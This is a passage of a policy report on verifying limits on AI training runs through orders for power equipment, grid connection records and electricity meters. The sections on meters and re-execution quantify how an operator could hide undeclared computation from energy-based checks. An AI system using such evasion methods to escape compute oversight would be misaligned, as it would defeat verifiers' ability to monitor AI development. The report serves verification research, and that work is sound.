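Rack power shelves are more specific to AI than transformers are, because AI racks use much more power than traditional server racks. Chen and colleagues put a traditional rack at 7 to 10 kW and an AI rack at 30 kW to more than 100 kW. A Vera Rubin rack uses up to 227 kW, so it needs at least seven 33 kW shelves, a common size for Blackwell racks. An order with more than 100 kW of shelves per rack is almost certainly for an AI system or another kind of supercomputer.

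However, the shelf maker's customer is often the server assembler, which ships the shelves inside its racks, so the shelf maker may never learn where they go. Its records are more useful for checking the assembler. If an assembler reports 400 racks but bought enough shelves for 600, it should have the remaining shelves in stock or be able to explain where they went.

Orders for high-voltage direct-current equipment could provide better evidence of a data center's location. In 2025, NVIDIA announced plans for racks that take 800-volt direct current, starting in 2027. The building would convert the grid's alternating current before it reaches the racks, so the supplier would have to deliver and install the conversion equipment at the site. Few other buildings need direct current at that voltage and scale. Fast chargers for electric vehicles use similar components, but a charging station would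 rarely order 50 MW of them.

There are few enough suppliers to audit, but too many to embargo easily. NVIDIA's announcement named five makers of power components, including Delta, Lite-On and Megmeet, and several larger companies that supply the building's equipment. Megmeet is Chinese, so an embargo without China's help would leave a supplier available. An evader could also keep using racks that run on alternating current.

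Some suppliers may learn the purpose of a site even when the equipment they sell is ordinary. Siemens offers a reference design for supplying power to Vera Rubin NVL72 racks. A customer who orders according to that design reveals to Siemens which AI system it plans to install, even though a factory could use the same switchgear. A verifier should therefore ask suppliers for design documents as well as invoices.

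### The Iran procurement channel

No published proposal appears to target orders for power equipment. The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include chip registries, financial intelligence and monitoring of power consumption, but none has a category for these orders. Scher and colleagues, for example, use supply-chain records to trace chips and electricity data to find suspicious sites. *The Closing Window* (2026) wants governments to keep chip manufacturing concentrated and chip-making equipment out of unreliable countries. Baker and colleagues come closest, suggesting in two sentences that documents from data center suppliers could help reveal hidden sites, because data centers contain many specialised components besides chips. They class this as a supplement to stronger methods.

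Controls on nuclear trade offer more experience. Many goods that can help to make a nuclear weapon, such as carbon fiber and strong aluminium alloys, also have ordinary industrial uses. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran created a "procurement channel" for such goods. The JCPOA Procurement Working Group's *Information on the Procurement Channel* (2017) describes how it worked:

1. The exporter applied to its own government, which sent a proposal to the UN Security Council.
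2. The proposal described the goods, named the buyer and gave the purpose and place of use. An Iranian authority had to certify the purpose.
3. A working group of the agreement's members had 20 working days, or 30 with an extension, to make a recommendation. Approval required consensus.
4. The Security Council then had five working days to decide.
5. The exporting country had to obtain a right to check how and where Iran used the goods.

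Some sales needed only a notification, including equipment for light-water reactors.

By December 2024, five countries had submitted 52 proposals to Iran's procurement channel. Frazier (2024), in *Eighteenth six-month report of the Facilitator*, counts 37 approvals, five refusals and ten withdrawals, with an average processing time of 50 days. The largest sale known to have been stopped was a contract for Kazakhstan to sell Iran 950 tons of uranium concentrate, which Britain blocked, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran’s Procurement Channel (Part 2)*. Most of the early proposals were for ordinary industries such as cars, oil and medicine.

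Some goods bypassed the procurement channel. The Washington Institute's *Iran’s Procurement Channel (Part 1)* describes four shipments that the United Arab Emirates seized in 2016 and 2017, which included tungsten parts and a mass spectrometer. The United States reported that Iran had also obtained carbon fiber and aluminium alloys without approval, but the Washington Institute later noted that the UN did not determine whether these materials had needed approval. For the alloys, this depended on details such as their strength.

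National controls stopped at least one attempted purchase. *Iranian Atomic Energy Organization Attempted Carbon Fiber Procurement* (Albright and Stricker, 2016) reports that a supplier and its government refused to sell Iran tons of carbon fiber, far more than it needed for its permitted centrifuges. Comparing orders with declared needs would also work for power equipment, because a company with a declared 20 MW site has no obvious reason to buy transformers for 100 MW.

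The direct delay to ordinary trade seems to have been modest, at about seven weeks per proposal. The indirect effect is harder to judge. Officials had expected a flood of requests, but banks were reluctant to finance sales to Iran and some exporters did not know the rules. Iran may also have kept using its smuggling networks. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, the channel gradually fell out of use. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Report of the Joint Commission to the Security Council* (2025) records that the working group had met 99 times but had no proposals under review. UN sanctions on Iran returned that September.

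A similar channel for power equipment would have a much larger workload. The Iran channel handled about six proposals a year, while the example above involves 1,000 addresses a year in a single country. Requiring prior approval for each would be excessive, but a duty to report would be practical. A government that wanted to review the largest orders could do so while the factory builds the transformer, so a 50-day review would not lengthen the 128-week wait.

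The Iran channel also made the exporting country responsible for seeking approval, which let Iran blame exporters when goods arrived without it. A register of power equipment should require both the maker and the buyer to report each order, so that an order reported by only one of them would stand out. It should also set thresholds for a buyer's total purchases, because buyers could avoid a per-order threshold by placing many small orders. The Washington Institute suspected that Iran might be avoiding limits this way, by buying just below them.

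### Early warning or withholding supply

A verifier could use equipment orders to find new sites early, or a government could stop manufacturers from supplying sites that break the rule. The two aims can conflict. The Washington Institute points out that intelligence officers often prefer to watch a purchasing network, because seizing its goods may drive it to suppliers they can't observe.

Early warning is the more promising use. It does not need every maker to cooperate, since missing a transformer order may not matter if the verifier sees the orders for chillers and switchgear. But its value will fall as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' computation per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, the 10^26 FLOP run that needs 20 MW of Vera Rubin racks today would need only about 5 MW in three years, and an order for 5 MW of transformers could easily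 come from a hospital.

Withholding supply would require cooperation from hundreds of makers, including Chinese ones. If American, European and South Korean companies all refused an order, the buyer could turn to China and might even receive its transformers sooner. Batteries would be even harder to withhold, because China has by far the largest share of manufacturing for batteries and similar energy technology, according to the IEA's *Strengthening supply chains can improve resilience and reduce economic security risks*. Foreign makers would have almost no leverage over China itself. Large gas turbines would be easier to withhold because few companies make them, but a site can get power from the grid, smaller engines or fuel cells instead.

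A broad embargo could also hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports on a Johns Hopkins University study in which a trade disruption would raise the US transformer shortfall to 25 percent. Refusing orders only from data centers would instead ease the shortage, since the same study attributes up to two-thirds of the supply gap to them. Data center developers can now outbid utilities for scarce equipment, and households eventually pay for this through their electricity bills, as the study's lead author explains in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026).

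Second-hand equipment weakens both uses. About 55 percent of the distribution transformers in service in the United States are more than 33 years old, so a used one can have decades of life left. A developer could also take over a closed factory or a cryptocurrency mine with its substation in place. The 137 American mines that Koopmanschap and Barten mention have a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, enough for about a hundred 100 MW sites. New orders would reveal little about such a conversion, except perhaps orders for cooling equipment. A register should therefore include existing substations above a certain size and require owners to report when they sell or move the transformers.

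Stockpiles are a similar problem, because an embargo would have no effect until they ran out. Utilities stockpiled pole-mounted transformers in 2022 and 2023, and a government that expected an agreement on AI could do the same with larger ones. A verifier could still detect the stockpile from makers' older sales records, so an agreement should require makers to hand over at least five years of records.

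## Grid connection requests and agreements

A developer who buys second-hand transformers still has to ask a utility for a connection, unless the site will generate all its own power. The connection process therefore covers some sites that a register of equipment orders would miss. It also produces more detailed records, because a utility has to know how a new customer will draw power before deciding what to build.

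### From inquiry to meter

Suppose a developer wants 100 MW for a new site in Ohio. Utilities organize the process differently, but it usually goes through these steps:

| Step | What the record contains | Who holds it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | County or plot of land, rough size, target date | Utility | No |
| Application | Legal customer, exact site, peak megawatts, yearly ramp schedule, backup supply | Utility | Rarely |
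| Deposit | Amount and payer | Utility or grid operator | No |
| Engineering study | Electrical diagram, equipment models, grid upgrades and their cost | Utility and grid operator | Upgrades often, equipment models no |
| Agreement | Legal customer, contracted megawatts, minimum payments, financial guarantee | Utility, sometimes the state regulator | Sometimes, with parts blacked out |
| Construction | Substation plans, line routes, permits | Utility, state and local authorities | Mostly |
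| Energization | Date, capacity available at first, test results | Utility and grid operator | Rarely |
| Metering | Consumption every 15 minutes or every hour, sometimes live readings | Utility and grid operator | No |

An inquiry costs almost nothing, so a developer can ask ten utilities about the same project, often through a broker. The application is more useful to a verifier. In it, the developer might request 20 MW for the first year, 60 MW for the second and 100 MW for the third. A verifier could use this ramp schedule to estimate when the site will have enough power for a training run of a given size.

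Deposits are small by industry standards. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which operates the grid in much of the central United States, charges a nonrefundable $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit for its main study. Further studies can add $225,000. These figures come from *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) addressed to another grid operator, PJM. FERC expected SPP's deposits to discourage speculative requests. But the total of $335,000 is not much more than the price of one eight-GPU server in the EarthMade case, so a company planning to spend billions could easily afford to apply in several places.

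The applicant supplies computer models of its electrical equipment for the engineering study. Utilities want these models because data centers can disconnect from the grid suddenly. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost simultaneously, and the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand. The models cover equipment such as power supplies, the UPS and cooling, so a verifier could ask the makers of that equipment what they delivered. A utility can do the study without knowing which accelerators the site will use.

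Some results of these studies become public because other customers may have to pay for the upgrades. In PJM's region, for example, the utility Dominion publishes slides on proposed substations. The slides usually give the location, date and expected load, and often describe the customer as a data center, but leave out the company's name.

The agreement is the first record that involves a substantial financial commitment. The customer commits to a number of megawatts and usually to minimum payments, which it must guarantee. A new company with no assets can't provide that guarantee alone, so it needs cash, a bank's letter of credit or a promise from its parent company. For a verifier, the guarantee may therefore be more informative than the customer's name.

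### Who has authority in the United States

No single American regulator can demand all of these records. Bloomberg Government's *PJM Tackling Data Center Demand Requires Federal, State Juggling* explains that federal regulators oversee interstate wholesale sales, while states regulate sales to final customers, such as data centers. FERC also regulates interstate transmission. States decide which companies may sell power to a data center and where anyone may build one.

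The application for retail service and the contract fall mainly under state jurisdiction, and a state utility commission can order the utility to produce them. The study of the transmission system falls under federal jurisdiction, at least where FERC has authority over the utility.

FERC regulates six regional grid operators. PJM, the largest, covers 13 states, and the others are SPP, MISO in the Midwest and South, and the operators for California, New York and New England. The Texas operator, ERCOT, runs a largely separate grid, and Texas regulates its wholesale sales. Large parts of the Southeast and West have no regional operator. Some city-owned utilities and cooperatives are outside much of FERC's authority, even within PJM. A verifier would need to combine records from all of these to get a complete national list.

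### FERC's orders of June 2026

In October 2025, the US Department of Energy asked FERC to consider standard national connection procedures. They would have applied to connections above 20 MW and included standard deposits and withdrawal penalties, according to National Law Review. State regulators objected that FERC would be taking over their role.

On 18 June 2026, FERC chose a narrower approach and sent separate orders to the six grid operators, giving each 60 days to justify its existing rules for large customers or propose new ones. Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* points out that the orders don't set standard national rules or apply to utilities outside the six regions.

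FERC suggests defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that needs at least 50 MW at a single site and connects at more than 69 kilovolts. Several of the requirements it asked operators to consider would help a verifier:

- Applicants would disclose any similar requests that they have pending for the same customer.
- Applicants would describe how the load will behave. After connection, the operator would receive hourly forecasts and live readings.
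- The customer would pay for equipment that lets the operator disconnect the site remotely in an emergency.
- Operators would publish a searchable list of large additions and the estimated cost of the grid upgrades for each.

The last item comes from White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, which also describes how FERC wants to deal with "no-shows", customers that never arrive after the utility has built the upgrades. The party buying transmission service for the data center would have to guarantee a minimum payment based on the megawatts it requested.

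FERC also wants data centers beside a power plant to pay for some grid services based on their total consumption, even when they draw nothing from the grid. Charging them correctly requires measuring that total, which could give a verifier a reading for sites whose grid meters show very little, though not for sites without any grid connection.

A faster connection process would give a verifier less warning. FERC thinks a study should take no more than 60 to 90 days, whereas White & Case report that some operators need about nine months. The risk of surprise is already growing because large customers in SPP's region often request power only months before they want to start.

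### The October ruling and the November proposals

PJM had also been working on a plan that would let it cut power during shortages to new data centers that did not bring their own supply. On 9 October, FERC rejected most of this plan because it intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. The commissioners wrote that the Federal Power Act leaves retail sales "to the states alone", according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). Two small parts survived, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). RTO Insider reports that FERC has also denied a complaint by PJM's market monitor, which sought to establish that PJM has the authority to refuse large customers.

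These rulings suggest that a federal verifier could get information from grid records more easily than it could use the grid to enforce a rule. FERC claims exclusive authority over transmission studies, which contain much of the relevant data. But if FERC can't let PJM cut off data centers to protect the power supply, it probably lacks the authority to cut them off for breaking a limit on AI training. Congress would probably have to pass a new law to allow that.

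*PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reports that in July PJM announced a registry of data centers and other large users whose power it might curtail. The October ruling undermined much of the registry's original purpose. A registry that only collected information would probably meet less resistance. The Department of Energy wants similar records so that the right customers pay for new power plants. Its filing, described in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026), called for continuous tracking of whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled". A verifier would need the same history to tell real sites from abandoned plans.

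Grid operators filed their main proposals on 16 November. PJM wants to study large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible customers, customers that bring their own generating capacity, and cost transparency. Climate Solutions Law (2026) reported in July that MISO had already planned to study large customers and their power plants together. Joint studies would make a verifier's work easier because a single file would link a data center to the power plant built to supply it.

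### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has its own rules. Senate Bill 6, the 2025 law that Chen and colleagues describe, applies to new customers of 75 MW or more in ERCOT's region, and the state's regulators may lower the threshold. It has four main parts:

1. The applicant pays at least $100,000 for the initial study and shows that it controls the site.
2. The applicant discloses whether it is pursuing a similar request that might lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one.
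3. The customer reports its backup generators.
4. A customer that connects after 2025 needs equipment that allows the grid to cut it off during forced blackouts. In an energy emergency, ERCOT can also have large customers reduce their demand or switch to their backup generators.

In March 2026, ERCOT proposed adding a similar disclosure requirement to Batch Zero, its plan to study many large requests together instead of one by one. FERC cites that proposal as a model for PJM.

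The disclosure duty makes the Texas queue more useful as evidence. But the duty depends on developers answering honestly, and a developer could make each request through a different company. ERCOT can't check an answer against applications in Ohio or Virginia unless the operators there share their records.

The duty to install disconnection equipment might matter more to a verifier. If governments agreed to pause large training runs, every large new site in Texas would already have this equipment, though the law allows its use only in grid emergencies. Disconnecting a site would not necessarily stop its computing, because most data centers have backup generators, and the law treats running them as an alternative to reducing demand. The reports on backup generators would therefore help a verifier judge how long a site could keep running without the grid.

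### Federal surveys and reliability rules

A national energy survey could cover utilities in every region, including those that FERC's June orders don't reach. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistics agency, already surveys factories and commercial buildings, but it has no long-established survey of data centers.

The EIA's experience with cryptocurrency miners suggests that such a survey could meet legal resistance. In January 2024, the agency used an emergency procedure to make miners report their electricity use. The mining company Riot and a trade group sued, and a federal judge in Texas blocked the survey within weeks. The EIA then agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The dispute was largely about the emergency procedure, so the agency may still be able to demand such data. It has since been testing a survey of data centers on a small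 scale. Even a compulsory survey would rely on the operators' own answers, so utilities would have to supply meter readings to check them against.

Stronger reliability rules may give grid operators better technical data on each site, including more accurate models and faster measurements. In September 2025, NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, issued an alert about large loads that recommended action but did not require it. Orrick's *FERC Grapples With Surging Reliability and Interconnection Demands From Data Centers* (2025) lists inadequate computer models and weak technical requirements among the problems NERC found. In March 2026 NERC published a paper on gaps in the existing standards, and in May it released a draft guideline. Because reliability rules are meant to prevent blackouts, they are unlikely to cover the number of chips at a site or the owner's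 plans for them.

### The European Union and Ireland

Since 2024, the European Union has required operators to report every year to a European database on any data center whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kW. The reports cover energy and water consumption, floor area, the reuse of waste heat and the site's share of renewable energy. Data centers that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

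Only about a third of the data centers required to report did so in the first round. The public sees only national totals, so outsiders can't easily tell which data centers didn't report. If each network company gave the authorities a list of its large data center customers, officials could check it against the list of those that reported and write to the rest.

Ireland, which is also subject to the European rules, has much more central control over connections. State-owned ESB owns the transmission and distribution networks, and EirGrid, also state-owned, operates the transmission system. The national statistics office uses ESB's meter readings to calculate data centers' electricity consumption, which was 22 percent of the country's metered total in 2024. This method doesn't depend on data centers answering a questionnaire, but the office has to know which meters are theirs.

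Ireland's energy regulator decided in December 2025 that large new data centers must provide generation or storage to match their demand, either on site or nearby. The generators must take part in the electricity market, so the authorities will also have data on them. But the policy weakens the threat of disconnection, because each new site will have access to a substitute for the grid.

### How much computing fits below a threshold

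Grid rules base their thresholds on what could disturb the power supply. The table estimates how much training a site just below each threshold could do in 30 days. It uses the earlier example, in which 88 Vera Rubin racks drawing 20 MW perform 10^26 FLOP with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's factors for other computing equipment and peak overhead raise the whole site's demand to about 32 MW. The European threshold counts only computing equipment, so that row leaves out the overhead.

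| Rule | Threshold | Computation in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 500 kW | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| SPP, connections at 69 kilovolts or less | 10 MW | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Department of Energy's proposal | 20 MW | 6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| FERC's suggested definition | 50 MW | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Texas | 75 MW | 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

A European site below the reporting threshold could exceed the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP, in about two weeks. A site just under the Texas threshold would need a little over four months to reach the highest proposed limit, 10^27 FLOP. The American thresholds would therefore be too high even for a fairly permissive rule, unless the verifier also limited how long a run could last.

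A utility will still have an account for a smaller customer, but it may not have asked the questions that the rules require it to ask a large one.

FERC's definition covers only new customers, while SPP's also covers an increase in an existing customer's load. Neither would clearly apply to a cryptocurrency mine that replaced its machines with AI servers and kept the same connection, because its demand on the grid would not rise.

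### False signals in the queue

Many of the projects in connection queues will never be built. Some developers ask several utilities about one project and build wherever they get power first. Others request a connection without having a customer, hoping to sell the site once it has a connection.

Ohio is a good test of how many requests are serious. The utility AEP had more than 30 GW of data center requests there. In July 2025, state regulators approved a tariff that requires large new data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they sign up for, whether or not they use it. Requests then fell to about 13 GW. The drop isn't an exact measure of speculation, because some of the withdrawn projects may have been real but too expensive under the new terms. Still, a verifier who had treated every request as a future site would have planned for more than twice the capacity developers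 were willing to pay for.

Forecasts based on such requests also change quickly. PJM expected its peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centers. One utility in its region, Commonwealth Edison, raised its estimate of new large loads by 6 GW in one year, to 11 GW by 2040.

These false signals are a manageable nuisance for a verifier. A speculative request leads to a wasted inquiry, which is less serious than missing a request that could have revealed a site. A project is probably real if it has a signed agreement, a financial guarantee and transformers ordered for the same address. The verifier can start with projects that have the first two, then check for transformer orders.

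Developers often use subsidiaries with unfamiliar names to keep land prices down and hide their plans from competitors, which makes grid records harder to trace to their owners. Google used a company called Sharka for a data center in Midlothian, Texas. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy applied to build power plants for Meta's huge data center, and the customer in the application was a Meta subsidiary called Laidley. Reporters and regulators connected both names to their owners, but doing so for hundreds of sites could take a verifier much longer. If the customer is a landlord, even the parent company's name doesn't identify the AI developer.

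Approved capacity can also exceed actual use for years. PJM's transmission owners told FERC that many data centers begin with a much smaller load than they eventually reach. If a site has a contract for 300 MW and draws 60, the contract shows only how far the site could grow without another request. That limit matters because the owner could fill the remaining 240 MW with undeclared servers. The verifier would have to detect that growth from meter readings.

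Even a perfect connection record would not identify the workload, because the same 100 MW could be used to train a model, answer users' questions or store photographs. The application may describe how quickly the load can rise and fall, and such fluctuations can offer some clues about training, but the utility has no reason to ask which program causes them.

### What a verifier would need added

Most of the missing information would fit into a few more questions on the application, with a duty to update the answers:

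- The ultimate owner of the customer, and the company that will use the computing. A landlord would add the user's name when it signs a lease.
- The intended use of the site, and notice of any later change. This would cover converted factories and cryptocurrency mines.
- The power demand of the computing equipment alone. Without it, a verifier has to guess the facility overhead.
- The model and number of accelerators, added when the servers arrive. The verifier could compare them with the register that assemblers keep.
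- All generation and batteries on the site, with a meter that records total consumption.
- Other sites with which the same user plans to share training runs.
- A project number that stays the same in every utility's records and on orders for power equipment.

Utilities could check some of these answers themselves, such as the size of the generators, but they could not check the number of accelerators and do not particularly want to inspect AI companies. It would make more sense for the verifier to collect and check the details about chips and users, and for the utility to refuse a connection until the customer shows a receipt from the verifier. In the United States, state law would probably have to create that condition, since it concerns retail service.

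The extra work would be modest for new sites. At the growth rate Wood Mackenzie expects, American utilities would connect around 215 data centers of 100 MW every year. Smaller sites would add many more connections, and existing sites would need a separate registration.

### Trade secrets and grid security

Developers have reasonable grounds for secrecy. A competitor could use an application to learn where a company plans to expand, how fast, and perhaps which chips it will use. Landowners who learned of the plans could raise their prices. The cryptocurrency miners who sued the EIA also objected to handing over confidential business information.

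A verifier doesn't need to publish what it receives. Utilities already hold much of this information, and the EU database keeps individual reports confidential. Some of the information is also secret only until construction begins, because a 100 MW building is hard to hide after that. A government could therefore publish the location and size when work starts and keep the details about chips private.

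A closed database, however, prevents journalists and researchers from comparing a site's expected load with what its owner has announced, as they can when Dominion publishes the expected load of a new substation. It also prevents them from noticing that the authorities have failed to follow up on missing reports. Publishing how many sites owe a report and how many have sent one would reveal poor compliance without exposing any company's plans.

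Grid security is a more serious concern. A central file of electrical diagrams, protection settings and disconnection equipment would be very useful to anyone planning an attack. Remote disconnection is also dangerous, because an intruder who switched off several gigawatts of data centers at once could destabilize the grid. Grid operators already treat the accidental loss of 1,500 MW in Virginia as a warning.

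The address, owner, contracted megawatts and monthly consumption would be enough for a verifier to find sites and choose which to inspect. The more dangerous material, such as diagrams and settings, could stay with the utility. FERC already has rules for sharing sensitive information about energy infrastructure with people who have a legitimate need and sign a confidentiality agreement. The verifier should have no direct access to the disconnection switch. If it found a violation, it could ask the grid operator to reduce the site's supply in stages, which would give the operator time to keep the rest of the system stable.

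## What electricity measurements reveal about a training run

The contract for a grid connection sets how much power a site may draw, and meters record how much it actually draws. From the total energy used over a month or a year, a verifier can estimate an upper limit on how much computing the site has done. Second-to-second changes in power may indicate whether the chips are training a model. An ordinary billing meter can measure total energy but is far too slow to record these changes.

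### From energy to a ceiling on computing

Compute accounting needs an estimate of how much work a site's chips could have done. Electricity gives one, through a shorter form of the earlier formula:

Greatest FLOP = (metered energy ÷ facility overhead) × FLOP per joule

An H100 that draws 1.3 kW, including its share of the server's power, and runs at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak performs about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. A Vera Rubin rack at 35 percent of its 8-bit peak performs about 19 × 10^11, more than six times as many. To calculate a safe upper limit on computation from electricity use, the verifier has to assume the most efficient chips, number format and software that the site could plausibly be using.

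All three terms are uncertain. Good billing meters are accurate to about 0.2 percent. Random errors mostly cancel out over a year, but a meter that always reads slightly low will still understate the total.

Facility overhead is a larger problem. *Power Grid Infrastructure for AI Data Centers* (Sajadi, Za'ter and colleagues, 2026) puts the PUE of most modern AI sites at 1.05 to 1.15. At a site that draws 1 GW, the computing equipment could therefore be using between 870 and 952 MW. The verifier can remove most of that uncertainty by metering the computing equipment separately from the cooling.

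FLOP per joule is the hardest term to estimate. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements of a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The manufacturer rates the server at 10.2 kW, but it drew a median of 7.92 kW while training a model with 13 billion parameters. That is 0.99 kW per GPU instead of 1.3, so the same energy could run about 30 percent more chips than the rating suggests.

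Latif and colleagues also trained one image classifier twice, changing only the number of images it processed at a time. Training took 123 kWh with 512 images at a time and 30 kWh with 4,096. An operator could therefore declare the less efficient run, carry out the more efficient one, and use the remaining 93 kWh for something else while the energy total still matched the declaration.

Servers use a lot of power even when idle. The Brookhaven server, for example, still drew 1.86 kW, over a fifth of its maximum. A pause that let owners leave their servers switched on would therefore be harder to verify than one that required them to cut the power.

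### A 1 percent error at a 1 GW site

Suppose a verifier underestimates the energy used by the servers at a 1 GW site by 1 percent. That error is 10 MW, which over a year comes to 88 GWh, or 3.15 × 10^14 joules. The table shows how much computing that energy could support and how small the error would have to be to rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP.

| Hardware and number format | FLOP in a year on 10 MW | Error that could hide 10^26 FLOP |
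|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 percent |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.7 × 10^26 | 0.6 percent |
| Vera Rubin, 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^26 | 0.6 percent |
| Vera Rubin, 8-bit | 6.1 × 10^26 | 0.16 percent |

The H100 rows use the rated power. With the power that Latif and colleagues measured, the figure in the first row would rise to about 1.3 × 10^26.

On current hardware, a 1 percent error could therefore hide 600 times the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP, and more than half of the most permissive, 10^27 FLOP. Ruling out a run of 10^26 FLOP would require the whole calculation to be more accurate than a good billing meter. The amount that could be hidden falls with the size of the site, and at 20 MW a 1 percent error hides only about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP a year.

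### How much work a power meter can miss

The example above assumes that the verifier knows how much computing is done per joule. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what happens if the operator can choose that amount. On NVIDIA's A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of this range came from the number format, and the values being multiplied changed the energy by a further factor of almost two.

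Suppose the verifier has confirmed that the declared work uses 16-bit numbers, which narrows the range to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The A100 can do 312 × 10^12 such operations per second, and the declared work takes up 42 percent of that:

- Declared work: 0.42 × 312 × 10^12 = 131 × 10^12 operations per second
- Power this work could honestly need: 144 to 287 W, a range of 143 W
- Uncertainty about the power the chip uses when idle: 41 W
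- Power that could go to hidden work: 143 + 41 = 184 W
- Hidden work at 0.51 picojoules per operation: about 360 × 10^12 operations per second

In the worst case, where every uncertain quantity favours the cheater, the hidden work comes to 1.16 times the chip's entire 16-bit capacity. It can exceed that capacity because it could use faster 8-bit numbers. When Kimpson and colleagues tried this on a real chip, they hid work equal to 41% of its capacity while using the same energy as an honest run.

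### Pairing meters with re-execution

The remedy is to find out what the declared work really costs. Baker and colleagues do this by combining sensors with re-execution, the re-running of declared work. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Meters on the power supply to each server count the chip-hours, meaning how many chips were active and for how long.
2. The operator declares its programs, data and models.
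3. The verifier re-runs samples on a trusted cluster, checks that the results match, and counts the operations.
4. The verifier calculates how many chip-hours the declared work would have taken if the operator had run it efficiently.
5. The operator has to explain the remaining chip-hours.

For example, 100,000 H100s running for 30 days provide 72 million chip-hours. If efficient software reaches 40 percent of peak, 9 × 10^25 FLOP of declared work accounts for about 63 million of them. The other 9 million chip-hours could have been used for about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of undeclared work.

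The result depends heavily on the assumed efficiency. If the best software could reach 50 percent, the declared work would account for only 51 million chip-hours, and the rest would be enough for 3.8 × 10^25 operations. But an honest operator with mediocre software would then appear to have done undeclared work. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such operators improve their software, which would also lower their electricity bills.

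They describe two other ways to do the accounting. The verifier could estimate the total operations from the energy used and limit how many may be repeats, since training software often recalculates results to save memory. Or it could check that the power pattern of each chip-hour fits the declared program. This check would complement counting chip-hours, because software that runs more efficiently than assumed would probably also change the power pattern.

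Re-executing a program can give a slightly different answer from the first run, for instance because the chips add rounded numbers in a different order. Baker and colleagues think that engineers can solve this for finished models by keeping the random choices, the grouping of requests and the arithmetic the same in both runs. Re-execution also requires the operator to keep some of its customers' prompts, which may be confidential. A disguised program could make the results of re-execution misleading, as well as the chip's own records.

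Kimpson and colleagues report that re-execution lowered the worst case for hidden work on the A100 from 1.16 times the chip's capacity to 0.34 times. The lower figure assumes that the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, which affects the energy per operation, but no method for checking clock speed is ready for use. Without that information, the worst case stays close to 1. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the idle power lower the 0.34 figure to 0.059.

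Even 0.059 would be large at a big site. If it held for 1 GW of H100s, it would amount to about 1.4 × 10^27 operations a year. This is only an indication, because Kimpson and colleagues' calculation covers one chip, not a whole facility. But it is a good reason to rely on chip-hours instead of energy, because the meter then only has to show that a chip was running.

### Why training makes the load rise and fall

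In ordinary training, thousands of chips work in lockstep, since none can start the next step until all have exchanged their gradients. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025) that a GPU can draw close to its maximum power while calculating and close to its idle power while communicating. Because all the chips do this together, the swings add up. Each cycle may take one second or tens of seconds, depending on the job.

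Checkpoints, when the software saves the run's progress, cause longer dips. Sajadi and colleagues note that the load can then fall from full power to near idle within seconds.

Serving customers normally produces a different pattern of power use from training. Millions of people send requests at unrelated moments, so total power use changes smoothly and follows the time of day, as Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Barrier to Bridge*.

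### What instruments have recorded

Individual training steps are hard to see in the power draw of a single chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham report that a single A100 drew about 370 W during training, and that this varied by only a few watts from step to step. The power stays steady because a single chip doesn't have to wait for others. The Brookhaven measurements of eight GPUs can't show individual steps either, because the instruments recorded the power once a minute.

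The swings are much clearer in a large cluster. Choukse and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, published a recording of the power drawn by a large training job on racks of H100s. Most of the fluctuation occurred at 0.2 to 3 hertz (cycles per second). They report that the swings can reach tens of megawatts in a single data center.

Bashir and colleagues describe demand on the grid changing by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when a job starts, stops or saves a checkpoint. Utilities' ordinary meters can't record these changes because the meters add up consumption over long periods. If a training step takes one second, a 15-minute reading averages 900 steps. Grid operators' live readings usually arrive every few seconds, which is also too slow.

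Some grid instruments are faster. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) measures voltage and current many times a second and precisely timestamps each measurement. *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers* (Jenkins, 2026) summarises a report on these instruments by NASPI, a group funded by the US Department of Energy. PMUs are very good at detecting slow oscillations from data centers, but their filtering causes them to miss or distort fast ones. Recorders of the full electrical waveform capture both, but produce far more data than utilities can easily send and store. NASPI recommends using PMUs and waveform recorders together.

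The slow oscillations matter most to a verifier. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) could probably track oscillations of 0.2 to 3 hertz, but it would have to be on the data center's own connection. Further away, it would record the combined effect of many customers.

### Telling training from other work

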